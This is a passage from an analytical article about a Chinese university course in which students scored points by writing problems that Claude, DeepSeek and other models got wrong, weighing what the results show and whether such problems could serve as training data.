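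The students were looking for failures, so none of this measures how good the models are in general. According to 陈, they had nearly a month and could use any tools. Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems in a course. A student who tries 200 of them will find about ten that it gets wrong, and can submit those. If the model repeats its mistakes, it scores zero on that paper, even though it can solve 95% of the problems in the course. 陈 also quotes Zheng Yuxuan, an algorithm specialist at a media-technology company, who thought the format worth trying but said that students' questions could not yet replace systematic testing.

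The results are not much better as a ranking. Claude came out best, but students had little reason to defeat it completely, since two of its mistakes were enough for full marks once both weaker models had failed every problem. Wang Xiaoyi, a professor of marketing at Zhejiang University, told Chen that the Chinese models suffer from a shortage of good Chinese text. That may be true, but this exam is weak evidence for it, because DeepSeek V4-Flash is a budget model and many of the problems tested careful arithmetic more than knowledge of Chinese sources.

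The press reports are also inconsistent about the most successful method. 上观新闻 reported that Xie Jinshu, who automated the writing of problems, ended with ten that all three models got wrong, but also reported in the same article that no student completely defeated Claude. Xie's mark was 97. If he had the usual 60 points for valid problems and no deductions, the other 37 points mean that the models gave at most 20 wrong answers out of 30. The most likely explanation is that Claude failed all ten problems in Xie's trials but got some right in the examination, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

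The format works better as a test of students, because a student has to understand a method well to see where a model will go wrong, and must be able to work out the correct answer. Low scorers often changed only the numbers in a textbook problem, which the models solved easily. The teaching assistant, Hong Zhonghua, who is probably the GenericAgent co-author of that name, read the instructions that students had given to AI during the term. Some had pasted in the whole assignment and submitted whatever came back, while others had revised their instructions repeatedly.

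That contrast fits Xiao's view that AI widens the gap between students, but the course cannot prove it. There was no similar class without AI for comparison, and the strong students may have been just as far ahead before. Money may also have played a part, since Xie ran GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's premium model, for four days, which some students may not have been able to afford.

Xiao plans to continue the examination and make it more systematic. He also thinks the problems could be used to train Chinese models. Developers call such problems hard examples, and they are useful because a model learns little from questions it can already answer. Chen reports the argument that books give models explicit knowledge but leave out much that experts know without writing it down, such as how they recognize a mistake. One problem from each student at China's more than 3,000 colleges and universities would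 produce over ten million.

The difficulty would be verifying each solution before using it, because neither the weaker students nor GPT-5.5 Pro reliably gave correct answers. A model trained on wrong answers would learn the mistakes.
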